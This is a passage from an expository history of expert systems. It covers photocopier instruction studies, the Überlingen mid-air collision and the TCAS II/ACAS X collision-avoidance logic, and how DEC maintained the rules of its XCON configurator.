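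Every display was appropriate to the machine state that triggered it, and the users' actions made sense for someone copying page by page. After the first run, one user asked aloud whether the copier had made four copies of the first page, and looked to the display for an answer. The display read "The copies have been made", which fitted both her understanding and the designer's. Suchman called this kind of trouble a garden path. The user makes a mistake that happens to satisfy the program's requirement, the next instruction appears to confirm it, and by the time something looks wrong, the cause is hard to trace.

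Suchman acknowledged that a check for this particular mistake is easy to imagine. The opening form already prompted for the approximate number of images, so a copier that counted sheets could have compared the two figures. But a check catches only mistakes that somebody has foreseen, and Suchman expected other versions of the trouble to be harder to test for. This is the qualification problem again, but the unforeseen conditions involve people's behaviour rather than hoses or crops.

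### The wrong cover

Several users made a different mistake while copying a bound document. They raised the handler, placed the journal on the glass, and read an instruction to slide the document cover left until it latched. The cover was a small part inside the Bound Document Aid, but the users thought it was the whole unit they had just lifted, and they pushed that down.

The program now had a job that required the unit to be open, but a sensor showed that it was closed. The program followed a sound rule for that situation and gave the instructions for opening the unit, so the display went back one step. But the users had just done something and got a new screen, and one of them concluded that they must have done it right. Her partner was less sure, because she hadn't slid anything to the left and had "just banged it down".

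When users recognised the instruction as one they had already followed, they looked for a reason. Some selected "Change task description", apparently hoping to move on, and got the opening form again. They then selected "Help", which offered help with the questions on the form, but they were puzzled about why they were back there. One user decided that the copier was supposed to do the next part by itself, and waited. Later she noticed a phrase on the display explaining that raising the handler would "enable placement of the bound document on the glass". She took this as a hint that the journal was in the wrong position. The phrase gave the general reason for the step, and the copier could not detect the journal's position.

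MYCIN suggests an obvious remedy, which is for programs to hold the reasons for their rules. Clancey and Swartout wanted this partly so that people could understand the advice. The photocopier complicates that remedy. It displayed true reasons for its instructions, but people who are having trouble with a machine read a reason as a comment on that trouble. The reasons could also be irrelevant to what users needed to know. When one pair were trying to work out which part was the document cover, the display explained that the cover shielded their eyes from the light.

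Some users got out of the loop by repeating all the steps. On the second pass they noticed that "slide" did not describe what they had done, so they looked for something that would slide and found the small cover.

Suchman attributed the confusion to habits people bring from conversation. When one person instructs another, a new instruction implies that the last action was acceptable, and silence implies that it was incomplete. A repeated instruction means either "do it again" or "you did it wrong". People do not usually respond to a mistake by going back to an earlier step without saying so, so the new users did not at first recognise that the copier had done this.

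These habits are strong. Suchman recounts an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor answered at random, but the students still found consistent advice in the answers. When one answer contradicted another, they supposed that he had changed his mind or had some deeper purpose. A photocopier's responses are far more orderly, so it is not surprising that users found meaning in them.

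### How a misread question becomes a false fact

In a third episode, a pair had finished their loose master copy and tried to make the two-sided copies, but the pages came out in the wrong order, so they decided to try again. The form still recorded that they were copying a bound document, which was true of their project as a whole, since they had started from a bound journal. But the program used the entry as a description of what they were about to copy. Although that was now a stack of loose sheets, the program displayed the instructions for making another master.

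The users first tried to get round this by faking the steps. One of them opened and closed the unit, hoping the machine would "think we're done". The trick failed only because she moved the wrong part; according to Suchman, opening and closing the small cover would have worked. Eventually they went back to the form and changed the answer on binding to "No", and one of them remarked that it was not bound any more.

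An entry that was true when they made it had become false, though no one had changed it. The greenhouse assistant's 30 was wrong in a similar way, because it was accurate on one scale and the rule used another. An inference engine has access only to what people enter and what sensors register, not to the greenhouse or the journal. It therefore treats a false fact exactly like a true one, and correct rules applied to that fact lead to a wrong conclusion.

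In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied a small group of technicians who used an expert system to diagnose faults in electromechanical equipment. The technicians knew much more about their equipment than Suchman's first-time users knew about the copier. The program directed the search, and the technicians were meant to make the observations it called for and enter the results. This division of work was inadequate because the instructions left out details that the technicians had to supply, the program could not handle some situations, and people had to notice and undo mistakes. Technicians who only followed instructions did worse than those who formed their own view of the fault and took an active part in the diagnosis.

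A hypothetical repair shows why a view of one's own would help. A conveyor motor will not start, and the program's rule is that if the fuse is good and there is no voltage at the motor, the relay is faulty. The program prompts for the voltage at the motor. The specialist who wrote the rule meant the voltage with the start button held down. The technician measures with the button released, correctly finds zero, and enters it, so the program recommends a new relay.

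A technician who only follows instructions fits the new relay, and the motor still does not start. If the program prompts for the voltage again, this technician has no reason to doubt the first reading, so measures the same way and enters zero again. Another technician, using the same program with the same correct rule, has heard the old relay click whenever someone pressed the button. The click does not prove the relay is good, but it makes a dead relay less likely, so this technician doubts the zero reading, repeats the measurement with the button down, and finds full voltage, which means the fault is in the motor.

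Misreadings are harder to catch than typing errors. If a technician mistypes one yes-or-no answer in 20 at random, a program that shows every question twice and accepts only matching answers will accept a wrong answer about once in 400 questions. But a technician who has misunderstood the question will give the same wrong answer both times. Letting users enter how sure they are would not help much either, because a person who has misread a question is usually sure of the answer.

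Longer consultations make a misreading more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a user has a 1% chance of misreading each question, independently of the others. The chance of at least one misreading in a MYCIN consultation of 50 questions is then 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%, though many misreadings would not change the advice.

### Treating the person and the machine as one system

Two years before the technician study, Woods had criticized giving people this role in *Cognitive Technologies*. He described a hypothetical computer consultant that gathers data by questioning the user and then offers a solution. Its builders judge it by whether its solutions are usually correct, a standard for which Woods cited the MYCIN evaluation. They leave the user to collect data for the machine and to reject its solution when it is wrong. Woods argued that the designers were in effect using the human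 as an interface between the machine and its environment.

Woods mentioned a proposal to make physicians more willing to accept such a program by letting them enter the facts they considered important, even if the program did not use them. Physicians could then have typed in facts that MYCIN's dialogue had no place for, but the advice would have been the same. Woods thought this kind of resistance was very often a symptom of bad design rather than a fault in the user.

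Woods doubted that people could reject a machine's bad solutions without more help. The user is responsible for the outcome and may in principle overrule the machine, but doing so wrongly could have very serious consequences. He expected some users to reject its advice routinely and others to stop exercising judgement. Users who leave the problem-solving to a program may also lose the skill they need to recognise its mistakes.

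A person who sees only a program's final answers may add little to its accuracy. In an invented example, a program diagnoses 80 of 100 faults correctly, and a technician rejects 12 of the 20 wrong answers but also 16 of the 80 right ones. That leaves 64 correct diagnoses from the program. If the technician solves half of the 28 rejected cases unaided, the total is 78, which is worse than the program alone. A technician who rejects 16 of the wrong answers and only 8 of the right ones, and also solves half of the rejected cases, reaches 84. Woods described mathematical models of two decision makers in series that gave the same general result, that the combination can do better or worse than the machine alone.

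He proposed treating the person and the machine as one system, which he called a joint cognitive system, and judging it by what the two achieve together. A designer would begin by finding out where people currently go wrong. If they settle too early on one explanation, for example, a machine that presents its own solution might make matters worse, and one that helps them consider alternatives could be better. The user would be in charge, and the machine would answer questions such as what a given step would do or what side effects it would have.

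Part of Woods's evidence came from Alty and Coombs's studies of human advisors at a university computing service. They had found that the advisor controlled the unsatisfactory consultations, asking for particular facts, thinking for a while, and then giving a solution with little explanation of how they had reached it. The solution usually solved a problem, though often not the one that had brought the user there. In the better consultations, the advisor and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods saw two ways to build machines that work with users like this. A critiquing system comments on a plan the user has already made, and a graphic display lets the user see the state of the problem directly.

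Suchman's thesis suggests a smaller fix for the photocopier. She describes transcripts in which an expert guided a novice through assembling a device, by telephone or by keyboard. Experts on the telephone more often asked the novice to identify a part before giving an instruction about it, and then asked whether the step had worked. Experts at keyboards tended to name the part in the instruction itself, as the copier's display did with "document cover". A separate prompt to find the small sliding cover inside the unit, shown before any instruction to close it, would probably have ended the loop.

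### How far the evidence reaches

Suchman's transcripts show how misunderstandings arise, but not how common they are. Her account of her methods doesn't give the number of participants, she chose jobs known to cause trouble, and she filmed only people who were new to the machine. She defended using beginners by arguing that their difficulties reveal work that practised users do without anyone noticing. She also wrote that she was using this particular design to examine the idea that people act by carrying out plans, not criticising it. The technician study was also small. Both studies involved systems of the 1980s, and a present-day copier could have moving pictures, more sensors and clearer names for its parts.

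Better equipment would remove some of these failures. A sensor could have detected that nobody had moved the small cover, and the designers could then have written a display for that mistake. But the program would still have to infer what the user means from its sensor readings. A sheet in the handler may be a whole document or the first page of several, and the copier registers the same thing in either case.

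One could also blame some of the episodes on bad writing. "Document cover" is a poor name for a small part inside a large one that also covers the document, and a specialist in instructions might have rejected it at the time. If so, the wording would count as a mistake in the system by the standard for correct rules. It is hard to blame the wording for the page-by-page copying, because the instruction to load all the originals was explicit. An old habit misled those users, as did the next display, which seemed to confirm that they had done the right thing.

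The technicians' success is also a limited guide to how other users would do. Forming a view of the fault helps the second technician in the conveyor example because that technician understands relays. The photocopier users also formed a view, that the machine copied one page at a time, and it misled them. Woods assumed that the person and the machine would each be expert in part of the problem, and thought that designers were almost always wrong to treat users as incompetent. These ideas fit technicians and physicians better than someone who has never seen the copier before. They also depend on the user having time to question the machine, which an office worker copying a journal has but a pilot with a collision warning does not.

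## Collision warnings in airliners: correct advice taken the wrong way

Large airliners carry a computer called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II. It warns the pilots when another aircraft comes too close and, if necessary, gives a spoken instruction such as "climb" or "descend". Pilots who misread a warning have about half a minute before the two aircraft meet. The United States Congress made the system compulsory on many passenger aircraft after an airliner and a private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986.

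TCAS II has the structure of an expert system, although nobody sold it as one and no user types in answers at a keyboard. Specialists wrote its thresholds and if-then logic by hand, and the computer applies them to the facts it receives. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains in a booklet on the system that the logic also contains many special conditions, which depend on the flight paths, the altitude and what the aircraft can do. The advice can therefore be correct in the same sense as a MYCIN prescription.

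### How TCAS II chooses its advice

TCAS II works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their automatic replies to track each aircraft's distance, altitude and bearing. It first issues a traffic advisory, spoken as "traffic, traffic", to prepare the pilots and help them look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction about vertical speed such as "climb, climb".

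The timing depends mainly on how soon the two aircraft will be closest together:

time in seconds = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles / closing speed in knots.

Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the threshold is 48 seconds for a traffic advisory and 35 seconds for a resolution advisory. The main rule is roughly that the system issues a resolution advisory if the time to closest approach is below 35 seconds and the aircraft either are within 700 feet of each other vertically or will reach the same altitude within 35 seconds.

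On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M and a Boeing 757 were flying at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany on paths that crossed at right angles. In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigation bureau BFU calculated a closing speed of 718 knots from the Tupolev's TCAS data. Both crews heard the traffic advisory when the aircraft were 9.94 nautical miles apart, which at that speed was 50 seconds before the closest approach. The resolution advisories came at 7.11 nautical miles, 36 seconds before the closest approach.

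Both alerts came slightly ahead of the thresholds, at least partly because TCAS uses a modified formula. The simple formula fails when aircraft approach each other slowly. If one aircraft is a mile behind another and overtaking it by 20 knots, the simple formula gives three minutes, so the pilots would get no warning even though they are already dangerously close. The modified formula adds a minimum distance, which is 1.1 nautical miles for a resolution advisory at this altitude.

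The program then chooses a direction. It projects the other aircraft's path, compares the effects of climbing and descending, and avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude where it can. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so its pilots got "descend" and the Tupolev's got "climb". The two TCAS computers exchange signals so that they choose opposite directions.

The designers assumed that pilots start to respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. That response would have moved each aircraft about 740 feet in the 36 seconds available, so the two would have passed nearly 1,500 feet apart. If one crew had complied and the other had stayed level, the gap would still have exceeded the program's 600-foot target at this altitude. The calculation no longer holds if one crew moves in the wrong direction.

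### The Überlingen collision

The Tupolev was taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. The Boeing was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. A single controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft. The times in the table are in UTC.

| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 9.9 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
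| 21:34:49 | 8.5 | Controller instructs the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | No instruction from the controller |
| 21:34:56 | 7.1 | TCAS: "climb, climb"; the crew begin to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the crew begin to descend |
| 21:35:03 | 5.7 | Controller repeats the instruction; the crew acknowledge it | Crew keep descending |
| 21:35:10 | 4.3 | Crew keep descending | TCAS: "increase descent"; the crew comply |
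| 21:35:19 | 2.5 | Crew keep descending | Crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 21:35:24 | 1.5 | TCAS: "increase climb"; the crew keep descending | Crew keep descending |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The wreckage fell near the town of Überlingen on Lake Constance, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

The Boeing's crew acted as the designers of TCAS had intended, and BFU judged that they had reacted correctly. The Tupolev's crew had been following the Boeing on their TCAS display for more than a minute and probably expected to have to avoid it. The captain, an instructor in the right-hand seat, ordered a descent before the controller had finished instructing them to descend. TCAS issued "climb, climb" just as the pilot at the controls pushed the nose down. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was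 indicating a climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?" The controller then called again, which ended the discussion.

The controller was repeating himself because nobody had acknowledged his first instruction. He did not know about the advisories, since the aircraft could not send them automatically to his screen. He also told the crew to look for traffic ahead on their right when the Boeing was ahead on their left. By the time the Boeing's pilots reported their descent, he had turned to another screen to deal with a delayed Airbus and didn't hear them.

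### Whether to follow TCAS or the controller

The controller gave his first instruction about a minute too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. The only other controller on the night shift had gone to rest, a practice the air navigation company had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the system, a visual conflict alert was out of service, and a telephone fault was taking up the time of the controller on duty. The BFU counted the late instruction among the immediate causes and the staffing among the systemic ones. These faults explain why the aircraft needed TCAS, but TCAS was supposed to prevent a collision even when a controller acted too late.

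The Tupolev's crew had received two incompatible instructions, and the documents available in 2002 did not settle clearly which took priority:

- In the Tupolev's flight operations manual, the most important means of avoiding a collision were a visual lookout and the correct execution of the controller's instructions. TCAS was an additional instrument. Yet the same manual prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory.
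- The manufacturer's guide for pilots described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. It also required pilots to follow a resolution advisory that conflicted with the controller's clearance, unless they invoked emergency authority.
- Under the procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization, advisories were there to assist pilots, who kept full authority to use their own judgement. The organization's warning against manoeuvring the opposite way stood in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications.
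- The Boeing operator's manual ruled out manoeuvres opposite to an advisory. Pilots could disregard one only if they had identified the other aircraft and clearly had no need to change course.

A leaflet from Europe's joint aviation authorities covered this conflict, and its advice was to follow TCAS, but it was not legally binding for either aircraft. Under Russia's right-of-way rules, a pilot who saw another aircraft on the left at the same altitude was supposed to descend. But German rules applied where the aircraft met, and the BFU thought right-of-way rules had no practical significance in this case. It listed the incomplete and partly contradictory regulations as a systemic cause.

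Misinterpretation is hard to separate from these faults. The captain knew what "climb" meant. According to BFU, he may have had high expectations of the controller, been reluctant to use TCAS to depart from a controller's instruction, or known too little about the system to realise that the Boeing would normally get the opposite advice. The investigators could not determine which. Only the lack of knowledge would clearly be a misinterpretation, because the captain would have taken "climb" as advice to his aircraft alone, when the rules treated it as half of a coordinated pair. Trusting the controller more than TCAS would be a mistaken choice between two instructions, and his manual partly supported that choice.

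His training could have removed either problem, but it was mostly theoretical. The operator had no simulator with TCAS, and neither pilot at the controls had ever followed a real resolution advisory. The Boeing's pilots had practised in a simulator, but their exercises had not included a conflict between TCAS and a controller.

The BFU argued that the design of TCAS allowed only one procedure, to follow a resolution advisory without delay and report it. Pilots cannot judge another aircraft's altitude by eye at night, and checking with the controller takes time they need for the manoeuvre. Woods's advice to question the machine does not suit this situation, because the Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds and no better information than TCAS had.

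There is still a case for leaving pilots some discretion. The FAA notes that TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and that its advice may conflict with the need to avoid high ground. Safety studies also show that TCAS will cause some near collisions, although there are less than a tenth as many in total with it as there would be without it. The FAA's guidance is therefore to follow the advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the flight or the crew can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. A pilot who understands the system can recognise these exceptions.

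### Why TCAS did not reverse its advice

Both aircraft had version 7.0 of TCAS II, which could change its mind. If the Boeing had received a new instruction to climb while the Tupolev continued to descend, the aircraft might have missed each other. BFU set out the conditions for such a reversal:

- the program must predict more vertical distance in the new direction than in the original one, and more than 100 feet;
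- the aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction;
- at least nine seconds must have passed since the first advisory;
- at least four seconds must remain before the predicted collision.

The timing conditions allowed a reversal from 21:35:05 until about 21:35:28, but the two aircraft were descending together at nearly the same rate, and the full set of conditions never held. The designers had good reason to make reversals difficult, since pilots would lose trust in a system that often switched between "climb" and "descend". But their rule relied on a disobedient crew soon putting some distance between the aircraft, so it failed when both moved up or down together, which is when a reversal could help most.

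The fault was in the logic, which had no adequate condition for the situation the Tupolev crew's response had created. Nobody had misread the reversal rule. The FAA later described this gap in the logic as a weakness and added new reversal logic in version 7.1, whose standard appeared in 2008. It linked the change to Überlingen and to a near collision in Japan in 2001, in which pilots had also manoeuvred against an advisory.

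Engineers then had to check that the new logic helped when one crew disobeyed and did no harm when both complied. Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated more than eight million encounters based on real aircraft tracks, including some in which one pilot ignored TCAS. The laboratory thus treated a pilot's failure to follow the advice as part of the problem the logic had to solve.

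### "Adjust vertical speed" becomes "Level off"

Another error in version 7.0 is a clearer example of misinterpretation, because it did not depend on a controller. An aircraft climbing or descending quickly towards another's altitude often needs only to climb or descend more slowly. The spoken advisory for this was "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", with a limit of 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute marked on the flight instruments. The correct response was always to reduce vertical speed, but some pilots increased it.

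As many as 23 incorrect responses a year were recorded or reported in Europe, according to a bulletin from IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations. This count does not show how likely a pilot was to make the mistake. In one incident, the crew of a climbing Airbus A320 increased their climb rate to more than 6,000 feet per minute. They overshot their assigned altitude by 1,200 feet and came within 300 feet vertically and 0.8 nautical miles horizontally of another A320. In simulations, a correct response levelled the aircraft off at its assigned altitude, and the other crew received no advisory.

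The spoken message left out the direction, much as the photocopier's "document cover" left users to guess which part was meant. Pilots could find the direction on the vertical speed indicator, which showed the range to aim for in green and the range to avoid in red, but they had to read it correctly under pressure. EASA's *Misinterpretation of ACAS Resolution Advisory (RA) Aural Annunciation Messages* (2009), a bulletin from the European aviation safety regulator, attributed the errors to pilots misinterpreting both the spoken message and the display.

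An earlier version of TCAS, 6.04a, announced "Reduce climb, reduce climb" or "Reduce descent, reduce descent", according to the FAA's list of announcements. Version 7.0 replaced both with the vaguer phrase, which some pilots misunderstood. It also made this kind of advisory the first step when two aircraft with TCAS were converging vertically but were still well separated. The designers had noticed that pilots ignored most advisories to reverse a climb or descent, so they switched to a milder one that matched what pilots probably intended to do anyway, which was to level off.

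The *CP115 (LOLO) Evaluation Report* (2007) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, assessed a proposal to replace the four speed limits with a single instruction, "Level off, level off". Version 7.1 of TCAS made this change. ACAS II Bulletin's *"Level off, level off" RA* (2014) explains that the pilot now has to promptly reduce the vertical speed to zero and stay level until the danger has passed or TCAS issues another advisory.

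If an aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet per minute could safely continue at 1,000, the old advisory would have let it keep climbing at the lower rate, while the new one stops the climb. The FAA accepted that this was stronger than necessary and made an exception to the principle that TCAS should disturb a flight as little as possible. The new advisory is slightly worse for a pilot who understood the old one perfectly, but specialists preferred it because it is much harder to carry out in the wrong direction.

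### ACAS X and the pilots who will use it

Since 2008, the FAA has also been funding a different kind of system, ACAS X, to eventually replace TCAS II. SKYbrary's *ACAS X* (2025) explains that its developers use dynamic programming, a mathematical method for making a series of decisions, to find the best advisories before the system flies. Engineers supply a model of how aircraft are likely to move in an encounter and a set of penalties for outcomes such as a collision or an unnecessary alert. A computer on the ground calculates which action has the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stores the results in tables, which the aircraft's computer looks up in flight.

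In an invented example, the system has thirty seconds until the closest approach and can either issue an advisory now or wait ten seconds. The engineers have set the penalty at 1 for an advisory and 1,000 for a collision.

- An immediate advisory leaves a 0.05% chance of a collision, so its expected cost is 1 + 0.0005 × 1,000 = 1.5.
- If the system waits, there is an 80% chance that the other aircraft levels off, at no cost. Otherwise the system has to issue a late advisory, which leaves a 0.2% chance of a collision and costs 1 + 0.002 × 1,000 = 3. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

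Waiting is better. Dynamic programming works backward in this way. It calculates the cost of the later decision first and uses it to judge the earlier one.

Now suppose the same system is used in a busier area where the other aircraft levels off only 40% of the time. Waiting then has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so an immediate advisory is better. The engineers have changed one probability, and the computer has worked out the new advice. They can also change the system's purpose. If unnecessary advisories are so disruptive in this airspace that each should carry a penalty of 4 instead of 1, the expected penalty is 4.5 for an immediate advisory and 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 for waiting, so waiting is again better.

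With TCAS II, specialists had to find and revise the affected rules by hand. For example, when aviation authorities reduced the vertical separation between cruising aircraft to 1,000 feet, the designers of version 7.0 lowered the alert thresholds. Computed tables make such changes easier, though engineers still have to test the result. The method also separates probabilities from values, which MYCIN's certainty factors had combined. It partly achieves Fox's idea of working out advice from the current aim, but only on the ground, because the tables in the aircraft are fixed. The tables also depend on the model used to compute them. If its designers did not know that two aircraft could descend together after one crew disobeyed, the tables could fail to account for that danger, as the hand-written reversal rule did.

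Pilots still have to understand the advice and carry it out. FlightGlobal reports that ACAS Xa, the version for ordinary airliners, will work alongside existing equipment and give pilots familiar display data. This means pilots won't have to learn a new display, but they could still follow a controller's "descend" instead of the system's "climb". Engineers can include the chance of wrong responses in the model, and the tables may then allow for them, but engineers can't learn from the calculation alone that pilots will take "adjust" to mean "increase".

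EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2023) proposed admitting ACAS Xa to European airspace, and the European Union then changed its rules. Aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats or a maximum take-off weight above 5.7 tonnes must now have either the newer ACAS Xa or the older TCAS II version 7.1, according to Aviacionline's *Nuevos sistemas ACAS Xa aprobados para el espacio aéreo europeo*.

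Adoption in the United States has been slow. The American standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020, and the FAA stopped accepting applications to certify new TCAS II designs in March 2022. Nobody had applied for certification under the new standard when the FAA prepared its undated slides, *Collision Avoidance Systems*. In April 2026, the House of Representatives passed the ALERT Act, a response to the January 2025 collision near Washington's Reagan airport. The bill would require ACAS X on large jets and regional aircraft with 30 or more seats that already have to carry TCAS. AVI-GO's *ALERT Act Passes House; Business Jet Operators Temporarily Exempt from Mandatory Retrofit* (2026) called the bill's prospects in the Senate uncertain.

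## XCON and other company systems: products and priorities that moved

TCAS II used version 7.0 of its logic for several years before version 7.1 replaced it, but a manufacturer's rules can go out of date much faster. In the 1980s, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used an expert system called XCON to check and complete customers' orders, and it changed about half of XCON's rules every year. XCON was one of the great commercial successes among expert systems, but it shows how much work a company may have to do to keep its rules correct. Many companies did not keep their expert systems going for long.

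### What counted as a correct order

DEC's customers ordered VAX computers by choosing from a wide range of components, and a typical system had about 90 of them. Some orders included incompatible parts and others lacked an essential one, according to *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account of his time at DEC. Before XCON, employees called technical editors checked the orders for these faults and wrote assembly instructions, but they could not keep up. According to Bobrow and colleagues, three earlier attempts to automate the job failed, at least partly because conventional programming methods made the programs hard to understand and change.

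John McDermott and his associates at Carnegie Mellon University built the fourth attempt, R1, which DEC's factories began using regularly in January 1980. The program worked out which substitutions and additions would make an order "consistent and complete", as McDermott put it in *The Formative Years*. It then drew diagrams showing where each component went and how it connected to the others. An order was therefore correct if its parts worked together and included everything the machine needed. A correct order could still be for the wrong computer, such as one far too small to run the customer's payroll.

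One of the rules, in the simplified form that Bobrow and colleagues give, goes roughly like this:

- if the program is currently fitting unibus modules into the backplane of one of the boxes,
- and it has decided which module to try,
- and some further conditions hold,
- then move on to checking the panel space for a multiplexer.

The unibus is one of the channels that link a VAX to its peripheral devices, and the modules are circuit boards that plug into a row of connectors called the backplane. A multiplexer lets several devices share a connection. XCON chained forward, matching its rules against a record of the partly built configuration. This rule only moves the program to its next task, without adding anything to the machine. Some conditions in MYCIN's rules similarly served mainly to keep the consultation in order.

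The other half of XCON's knowledge was a database of components. In 1980 it described 420 components, with about eight properties for each, such as voltage or the number of devices a controller could support. That comes to more than 3,000 facts, any of which could go out of date when DEC changed a product.

### From 250 rules to 6,200

Most of the early figures for the size of the rule base come from *R1 Revisited*, Judith Bachant and McDermott's 1984 retrospective. KubeDojo's online history, *The Rule-Based Fortune*, relays them. The last figure comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

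| Date | Rules (approximate) | What XCON could configure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | A demonstration of the central features | KubeDojo |
| Early 1980 | 750 | VAX-11/780 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| End of 1980 | 850 | VAX-11/780 | KubeDojo |
| 1982 | 2,000 | Also VAX-11/750, VAX-11/730 and PDP-11/23+ | KubeDojo |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | All DEC systems sold in significant volume | KubeDojo |
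| 1987 | 6,200 | No list given | Soloway and colleagues |

In 1986, Bobrow and colleagues put the total at about 3,500. That is probably an older count, since it is close to the late-1983 figure.

Changing half of 6,200 rules a year means changing about 60 a week. At that pace, DEC's staff changed 450 rules, the number in MYCIN's final version, in less than eight weeks. Bobrow and colleagues also report that developing the first prototype into the DEC product took more than 50 person-years. The rule base grew by about 2,750 rules in that time, or roughly 55 per person per year. Staff presumably spent the time testing and correcting old rules as well as writing new ones. If changing a rule took as long as adding one, 3,100 changes a year would require 56 people. Most changes were surely quicker than that, but the upkeep clearly still needed a whole department.

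A rule can change because it was wrong, because it was incomplete, or because DEC had started selling something else. The figure of 50% does not distinguish between these. Bobrow and colleagues do give a breakdown for the 2,500 or so rules that DEC added to the original system:

| Purpose of the added rules | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Major refinements of existing knowledge | Just under 40% | Just under 1,000 |
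| Minor refinements to improve the output | 10% | 250 |
| New types of computer | 35% | 875 |
| A wider definition of the task | 15% | 375 |

So DEC needed about half the additions because its products had changed or because it wanted the program to do more, not because the original rules had mistakes or gaps. These figures cover only rules that were added, not rules that were altered, and the proportions may have been different by 1987, when there were almost twice as many rules.

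Bobrow and colleagues state that XCON configured more than 97% of the orders DEC received for VAX-11 systems, and did so faster and more accurately than before. Customers paid only once their machines were working, so a missing part could delay payment. A Middlesex University lecture note, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, gives a total of 80,000 orders by 1986, an accuracy of 95% to 98%, and estimated savings of $25 million a year. These figures are secondhand, with no explanation of how anyone measured them. Even if they are right, between 1,600 and 4,000 of the orders contained errors.

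### How a new product can spoil a sound rule

An invented factory builds much simpler computers than DEC's. Each box has six slots and a 20-amp power supply, and every module in the catalogue draws 3 amps. The specialists supply three rules.

- Rule P: if a module has no place yet and a box has a free slot, put the module there.
- Rule Q: if a module has no place yet and no box has a free slot, add another box to the order.
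- Rule R: if the order has a second box, run the connecting cable from slot six of the first box.

All three are correct. Six modules draw 18 amps at most, so a box with room for a module always has power for it. Nobody mentions power in the interviews, because it has never made a difference. Rule R works because the factory never uses a second box until a module has filled slot six of the first.

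Then the company releases a faster module that draws 8 amps, and a customer orders one with five old ones. The five old modules go in first and draw a total of 15 amps. Rule P puts the new one in the sixth slot, which raises the total to 23 amps, and the power supply fails. Every specialist would have approved Rule P a month earlier, so this is a changed scenario, like the lavender in the greenhouse.

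A programmer corrects Rule P by requiring the box to have enough spare power. When the program gets the same order again, Rule P no longer applies to the new module, because only 5 amps are left, and Rule Q doesn't apply either, because there is still a free slot. The program therefore finishes without placing the 8-amp module. The programmer has to change Rule Q as well, so that it adds a box whenever no existing box can take the module. Now the new module goes into a second box, but Rule R runs the cable from slot six, which is empty, so that rule has to change too. One new product has required changes to three rules, only one of which was about where to put modules.

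Rules of this kind can affect each other without referring to each other, so their interactions are easy to miss. If Rule P changes the configuration record and Rules Q and R respond to that change, a programmer reading Rule P will find no mention of the others. With 750 rules, about 281,000 pairs could in principle interact, and with 6,200 rules, about 19 million could. The vast majority never do. Many changes to XCON stayed local because its rules applied only in certain contexts, such as fitting modules into a backplane. But someone still has to know which pairs interact. Bobrow and colleagues mention that repairs at DEC could mean redesigning a whole set of rules because of interactions with earlier ones.

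XCON's configurations were also more uniform than those of the technical editors, and DEC fine-tuned its factory to suit the more standard orders. This was an unexpected benefit, but it gave DEC another reason to be careful with the rules, because a change to them could now produce a good configuration that was awkward for the factory.

DEC did have the great advantage of deciding when its own products would change. Its engineers could warn the people responsible for the rules before the first order came in. Hospitals have less control over the changes their rules must account for.

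### The people who could change XCON

DEC could not just run the system as the university had delivered it. Polit recounts that the company set up a group to take over the rules, mostly DEC engineers with no particular knowledge of artificial intelligence. None of them knew OPS-4, the language the system was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could manage without the original developers. When DEC acquired a second expert system, the XCON group was too busy to maintain it, so the company had to train more people. Its eventual training programme combined a 14-week course with a nine-month apprenticeship, so replacing a maintainer who left could take about a year.

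Clancey had found that people who had not written MYCIN's rules had trouble modifying them, and XCON had the same problem on a larger scale. Soloway and colleagues reported in 1987 that the program performed satisfactorily but was becoming more and more difficult to change. A rule base can give good answers and still be almost impossible to adapt to new products, so an owner who looked only at XCON's configurations would not have noticed the problem.

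DEC responded with RIME, a new rule-based language, and a method for writing rules in it, and began to rewrite XCON using both. The method came out of an attempt to plan a tool to help people enter XCON's knowledge. The developers realised that they did not understand XCON's task well enough to design the tool, even though DEC used the program every day and it worked well. They had thousands of rules for configuring computers but no sufficiently clear general description of what the rules did.

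The invented factory shows how such a description might help. Rules P and Q both depend on whether a module fits in a box, but each tests this in its own way. If the factory had one definition of "fits" for all its rules, the programmer could have added the power limit once, and only the cable rule would have needed separate attention. Finding the shared ideas takes time, and somebody has to do it while the old rules are still in use and changing every week.

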